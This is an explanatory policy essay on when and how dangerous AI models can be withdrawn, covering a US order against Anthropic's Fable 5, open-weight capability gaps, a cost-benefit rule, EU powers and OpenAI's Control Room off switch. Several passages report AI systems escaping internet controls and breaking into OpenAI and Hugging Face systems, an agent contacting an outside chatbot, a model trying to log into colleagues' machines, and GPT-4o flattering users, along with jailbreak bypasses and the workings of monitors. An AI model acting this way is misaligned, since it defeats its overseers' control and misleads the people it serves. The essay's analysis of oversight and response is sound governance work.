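A government or large company that loses a foreign service can try to replace it with its own, as Russia did with its Mir cards. In May 2019, the United States imposed export controls on Huawei, and Google stopped supplying its apps and services for the company's new phones. Huawei lost the Play Store, Maps, Gmail and the background services that many other apps relied on, but it could keep using the open-source core of Android because Google had already published it.

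Huawei expanded its own app store and, in June 2021, began putting its own operating system, HarmonyOS, on phones. Chinese customers hardly noticed the loss because Google's services were already unavailable in China. European customers wanted Google's apps, and Huawei's phone sales there collapsed. American restrictions on its chip supply from 2020 also did great damage, so the fall in sales can't be attributed to losing Google alone. Huawei did not release a version of HarmonyOS that dropped support for Android apps until October 2024, more than five years after the cutoff.

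The International Criminal Court had an easier replacement available because programmers have been developing open-source email and word processors for decades. After the United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor and he reportedly lost his Microsoft email, the court decided in 2025 to move from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, a set of open-source programs from a company owned by the German government. That decision doesn't show that the court has a complete replacement in daily use.

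Some of Europe's substitutes for US technology were already in use before the June order, while others have only been promised. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the European Parliament had replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public-sector systems off Microsoft. None of these changes replaced a leading AI model.

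The funding was much less certain. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed a package that aimed for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and software over ten years. The package also aimed to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, but the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. The French AI company Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion but had not yet secured it.

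The immediate response to the order was mostly statements. Politicians in several countries called for European models. Within three days, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) urged Europe to build up its computing power, recruit engineers from abroad and develop its own frontier research.

Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to respond by developing and running its own capable models, but Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, tied to data centre investment and backed by trade threats (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Contracts alone would not have helped on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. A credible threat of trade retaliation might have made the US government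 hesitate.

European companies also had commercial reasons to stay with American models. Birchall (2026) reports in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* that Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, said there was no ready alternative. In a survey by CUDO Compute, 43% of British organisations still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty. CUDO Compute sells cloud computing and would benefit from a move away from the big American providers. A European company that needed a substitute that summer would probably have found it most practical to use another American company's model, or a Chinese open-weight model on a European server. If an American order had covered every leading US model, only the Chinese option would have remained.

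### How long a lead lasts

Withdrawing a model does temporarily remove a capability if the model is well ahead of its rivals, only its provider holds the weights, and few people have been able to distil it. Mythos Preview met these conditions when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Anthropic refused access to almost everyone, which affected outsiders much as a withdrawal would have.

A hosted rival still appeared the same month. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An attacker would have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use it. Open-weight models took longer to catch up.

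Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by testing an open-weight model and finding when a closed model first did equally well. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short hacking tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The research group Epoch AI tracks similar gaps in *Open-weight models*.

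| Models compared with the closed frontier | Ability tested | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |

Anthropic's comparison suggests that GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos Preview by four to five months, from April to the end of August. Epoch AI's longer estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from an index that combines several tests, so the model may have caught up sooner at building exploits than at hacking in general.

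These figures suggest that a withdrawal could keep a leading hacking capability from the general public for about four to seven months, or about one month if a rival's hosted model is an adequate substitute. Both periods start at the leading model's release, so if a government withdraws the model three months later, only one to four months remain before people can download something similar. Fable 5 had been public for three days when it was withdrawn, so almost all of its lead remained.

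These estimates come from a handful of models, and future gaps could be longer. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese government may also restrict what its companies publish. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to allow free release of basic models, review the security of more advanced ones and keep the most sensitive for use in China. But a thief who stole the leading model's weights could end its lead in a day.

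Defenders can use the delay to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. By Anthropic's count, organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But users aren't protected until they install the fixes. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but Mozilla had not yet sent them to users.

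## Whether withdrawal is a credible safety measure

Withdrawing a dangerous AI model is a credible safety measure if whoever decides can stop access in time and is willing to accept the losses, and if stopping access removes much of the danger. A developer that could switch a model off in a minute but would never give up the revenue offers the public little protection. Withdrawal also helps little if a rival keeps selling an equally dangerous model.

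How fast a shutdown needs to be depends on the danger. Someone using a hosted model to plan an attack over several months has to keep coming back to it, so a shutdown within a day would interrupt most of the work. An AI agent that has already broken into another company's network could do its damage in minutes.

Stopping access also requires the provider's cooperation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they run, and found that major providers already used the basic technology for fifteen of them commercially. None was adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself.

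### How a safety withdrawal differs from sanctions

A government imposes sanctions to put pressure on a target, so it wants the cutoff to hurt. A safety withdrawal is meant to remove a hazard, and any harm to users is an unwanted side effect.

Workarounds therefore undermine the withdrawal of an AI model more than they undermine sanctions. A Russian bank that loses SWIFT and falls back on secure fax lines needs more time and staff for every payment, so the sanctions still have some effect. An attacker who loses one AI model and finishes the job with an equally good one is delayed by perhaps an afternoon, which makes the victim no safer.

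A regulator that withdraws a dangerous model should want ordinary users to find a safe substitute as quickly as possible. Each hospital that moves to an older, safer model reduces the disruption without adding to the danger. The US Treasury, by contrast, was trying to stop Russians from finding substitutes when it warned foreign banks about Russia's Mir payment cards.

Sanctions and safety withdrawals also differ in scope. Sanctions apply to some users, so the provider has to identify them, and some will hide behind a VPN. A safety withdrawal usually applies to everyone. That makes it easier to carry out, because the provider doesn't have to identify anyone and a VPN can't restore access to a model that isn't running anywhere. But it also cuts off all the harmless users along with a few dangerous ones. If the provider knows who the dangerous users are, it can close their accounts instead.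 Closing accounts is not enough, though, if anyone who reads about a jailbreak online can use it, or if the model itself is misbehaving.

A government can also threaten withdrawal to pressure a developer, much as it would threaten sanctions. The June order had this effect, whether or not officials planned it. Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable 5, but within three weeks it had built a stricter filter and promised officials early access to future models. The pressure can work even when withdrawal barely reduces the danger, because the developer loses revenue whether or not attackers switch to other models. The threat is stronger when rivals offer good models, since customers who leave may not come back. But the developer has to believe the government would carry out the threat, which becomes harder to believe as more hospitals, banks and ministries depend on the model.

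### Weighing the danger against the disruption

A simple rule can show how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any law or company policy. Withdraw the model if

r × h × s > C

where r is the chance that the model causes a serious harm if it stays available, h is the size of that harm in dollars, s is the share of the risk that withdrawal removes, and C is the cost of the disruption to everyone affected.

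Whether withdrawing a dangerous model is worthwhile depends partly on what else attackers could use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of helping someone cause $100 billion of damage over the next six months, for an expected harm of $1 billion, and that withdrawing it would cause $500 million of disruption. If attackers have nothing comparable to turn to, withdrawal might remove 90% of the expected harm (s = 0.9). That benefit of $900 million exceeds the disruption, so withdrawal is worthwhile. If attackers could get most of the same help from a rival's model, withdrawal might remove only 20% of the expected harm (s = 0.2). The benefit would then be $200 million, which is less than the disruption.

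The cost of disruption grows as more people use the model and build it into their work. If C tripled to $1.5 billion, withdrawal would fail the test even if it removed all of the risk. With s at 0.9, the chance of harm would have to rise from 1% to about 1.7% for withdrawal to pass again. A developer that waits for better evidence may therefore have a weaker case for withdrawal by the time it gets that evidence.

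Notice and fallbacks both lower C, but notice leaves the model running in the meantime. If the risk is the same in each of the six months, a month's notice reduces s from 0.9 to 0.75, and the benefit falls from $900 million to $750 million. The notice is worth giving only if it saves users more than $150 million. A tested fallback avoids this loss because customers can switch to it on the day the model is shut down.

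The rule compares withdrawal with doing nothing, which is rarely the only other choice. Suppose a stricter filter would remove 80% of the risk and cost users $50 million in wrongly blocked requests. The filter would leave everyone $750 million better off, compared with $400 million for withdrawal. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was such a fix, but it wasn't ready on the day of the order. A developer in that position could sensibly withdraw the model for the two or three weeks it takes to build the filter, since a short cutoff costs much less than a permanent one.

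Nobody knows r or h this accurately, and the rule can't settle an argument about them, but it can help show what people are arguing about. In June, Anthropic was mostly arguing about s, because if weaker models could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 would remove almost none of the risk from the reported bypass. Officials were more worried about r, fearing that someone would soon find a wider bypass and reach the hacking skills that other models lacked.

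The rule also counts everyone's costs, whereas each decision-maker bears only some of them. Suppose the developer would lose $200 million of the $500 million, and expects to pay only $10 billion of the $100 billion in damage because most victims could never prove which model the attacker used. Withdrawal at s = 0.9 is then worth 1% of $10 billion times 0.9, or $90 million, to the developer. That is less than the $200 million it would lose, so it would rather keep selling the model, even though withdrawal is clearly better for society. A government official may instead be biased toward withdrawal, since the official loses none of the revenue but would get much of the blame for an attack.

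### What developers have been willing to stop

A provider can stop a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June. OpenAI repeatedly interrupted its own work in 2026, which is better evidence on whether developers will accept the consequences of stopping.

In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The model mainly involved was a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Withdrawing a public model therefore could not have prevented the break-ins.

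OpenAI responded by pausing research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold and that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone was using extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used to generate output.

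On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. On 28 September, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI called the decision a delay, while the Wall Street Journal reported that it was scrapping the release, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Either way, OpenAI gave up the October launch of a major product because of its own safety tests.

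These decisions show that a leading developer will accept real disruption for safety, but it made all of them before release. No customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, so the disruption fell almost entirely on OpenAI. The company now separates research, use by its own staff and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. In the rule, C is lowest in research and rises at each later stage, so these reviews are a sensible way to make stopping less disruptive. They don't show what OpenAI would do if it discovered a danger in a model that millions of people were already using.

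Two precedents are closer. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its employees' access to a model they were using because it had sometimes pursued goals its users didn't want. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model noticed that a computing resource was missing and, without a good reason, tried to log in to other employees' machines. A company can pause access for its own staff far more easily than for its customers.

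The other precedent did affect the public. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company went back to the previous version, so users lost almost nothing. Both cases suggest that a developer is willing to withdraw a model when the disruption is small.

Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily in June, although it had been on sale for only three days. Anthropic did not think the bypass was dangerous, so its refusal isn't evidence of how it would respond to a danger it took seriously. But the refusal shows that a government can't rely on voluntary withdrawal when the developer disagrees about the danger.

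Revenue also pushes a developer to keep a popular model running, or to bring it back early. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing capacity because demand for its Astra models was so strong, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Withdrawing a model in such demand would mean giving up a lot of revenue. Users can add to the pressure, as in August 2025, when their protests brought GPT-4o back within days.

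### Acting alone or together

If a developer withdraws a model on its own, the only effect may be that its users move to a competitor. OpenAI has similarly argued that a lab that holds back development on its own can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui notes that the labs may struggle to agree.

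OpenAI later proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before going beyond each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with a check of how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or how a lab would pass the check. It covers building new models, so labs would need a separate agreement about withdrawing models already on sale.

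Such an agreement would make withdrawal both more effective and more expensive. In the invented example, one developer alone might remove only 20% of the risk because a rival offers an equal model. If both developers withdrew their models, they might remove 90%. But customers would also lose their best fallback, so C would rise, perhaps more than in proportion to the number of models withdrawn. Joint withdrawal would be worthwhile only if the disruption cost less than $900 million.

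### Who can order a withdrawal

A company's senior management normally makes the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but the leaders who decide whether it has done so are also responsible for its revenue.

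Governments increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve AI companies' frameworks, note that new laws are making them part of reporting requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets out how the company meets its duties under Californian and EU law, and covers models it has already deployed. A company may find it harder to ignore a risk it has reported to a regulator, but reporting the risk does not take the model off the market.

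The European Commission has had a more direct power since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). Its AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum for breaches of the rules at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

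The fine alone might not be enough to make a company obey. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine, 3%, is $1.5 billion. If the company earned $10 billion a year in Europe from the model, obeying for two months would cost it more than that. But few companies would want to openly defy the regulator of such a large market, so the Commission probably has influence beyond the fine.

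Speed is a bigger weakness. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that providers have procedural rights taken from the EU's product safety rules, which normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. The Commission also needs to know that something is wrong. When its new powers began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

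The Commission's power also covers only the European market. If a provider withdrew a model there but kept it running elsewhere, people in Europe could still try to reach it with a VPN, as Italians did with ChatGPT in 2023. An attacker in a region where the model was still available wouldn't need one.

US agencies have to use powers that Congress created for other purposes. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, and the Pentagon can refuse to buy. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete AI models they built with improperly obtained data, beginning with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. But it did so in a settlement after an investigation, which is far too slow for an emergency. The June order reached all users only because Anthropic could not tell which were foreign, so if Congress wanted a dependable power, it would have to create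 a new one.

### A legal process or fast discretion

Anthropic wants Congress to write the rules down. After the controls ended, it called for them to be "codified in strong regulation" and applied equally to every developer of leading models, with a durable and transparent process. Its reasons are partly commercial, since it had just lost its best product for 19 days, and partly about safety, because people who defend computer networks need to know whether they will still have access to a powerful model next week.

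There is a good case for letting officials act fast and at their own discretion. An attacker who learns of a serious bypass can use it the same day, while a hearing and a court order might take weeks. Legislators can't list in advance every way a model might prove dangerous. Some evidence may come from intelligence agencies that can't publish it without revealing their sources.

Officials based the June order on a report that some of them later considered misleading, and the order Anthropic received didn't specify the security concern. If a government can withdraw a model without giving its reasons, it can also do so to punish a company it dislikes, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference. A developer that fears this may become less willing to tell officials about its safety problems.

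A law could allow both speed and review. Officials could order an immediate suspension that expires after ten days unless they show their evidence to a judge or an independent panel, in private if necessary. Users would lose about ten days of service to a mistaken order. In June, the government would have had to justify its order eight days before it lifted the controls. This arrangement would suit hosted models especially well, because a provider can restore one within about a day.

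### Preparing to switch a model off

The idea that developers should prepare to withdraw deployed models goes back at least to 2023, when Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published *Deployment Corrections*. Drawing on incident response in cybersecurity, the paper describes how a developer can respond when a model proves dangerous after release. The developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people can use the model, disable some of its abilities or shut it down. *Deployment Corrections* recommends that developers keep control over access, set up teams to plan these responses, and warn business customers in advance that such steps are possible. These proposals apply only to hosted models.

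OpenAI has since built a much faster cutoff system for its own research. The system, Control Room, tracks research jobs, such as training runs and tests, and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. A running job must keep renewing its permission to use the model. When a monitoring system or a person flags a job, Control Room marks it as stopped, and the servers that run the model reject its next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers reject every request until it works again, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains.

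This is an impressive off switch, but it works on OpenAI's research jobs and not on ChatGPT. The company says its public services run on a more centralised system that already has its own way to take a model offline. The 35 seconds also start only when someone decides to stop the job. In the September incident, the monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. If most of that time went on deciding, a faster switch would have helped very little.

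In August, OpenAI had tried to deal with slow decisions by setting a 30-minute limit. When its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have that long to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue. The September job ran for about five times the 30-minute limit after the review began, although the alert may not have been the kind that triggers the rule.

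Unlike OpenAI's rule, Anthropic's plan for serious jailbreaks of its public models puts the burden of proof on the case for intervening. The company says it will start deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately once it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The difference is partly reasonable, because withdrawing a public model could disrupt millions of people, while pausing a research job inconveniences a few colleagues. But a developer that waits until it has confirmed an attack on the power grid will often act too late. It could instead decide in advance how much unresolved doubt would justify a pause of a day or two.

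Customers also have to prepare, and banks have done the most. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to write and test exit plans for outside technology services that support important functions. A bank has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or run it itself. The Act also requires contracts for these services to include a transition period during which the old provider keeps the service running. An AI developer can't do that if a regulator orders it to stop at once, so a bank that uses AI for an important function needs a fallback it can switch to the same day.

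An exit plan might not have saved Amsterdam Trade Bank, because possible new suppliers feared the same sanctions as the old ones. A bank that loses an AI model for safety reasons should usually find a replacement more easily, because the order applies to the model, not the bank, and other providers have no legal reason to refuse the bank as a customer.

Drills would show whether these plans work. Software companies sometimes rehearse the removal of a feature with a "brownout", in which they switch it off for a few hours to show customers what depends on it. GitHub did this in 2021 before it stopped accepting passwords from programmers uploading code. An AI developer could announce an hour in which requests to its leading model would fail or go to an older one. A customer whose program had been hiding such errors would discover the problem at a quiet time, with the model due back within the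 hour. Some customers would object, and a hospital might need an exemption, but it would still have to test its fallback some other way.
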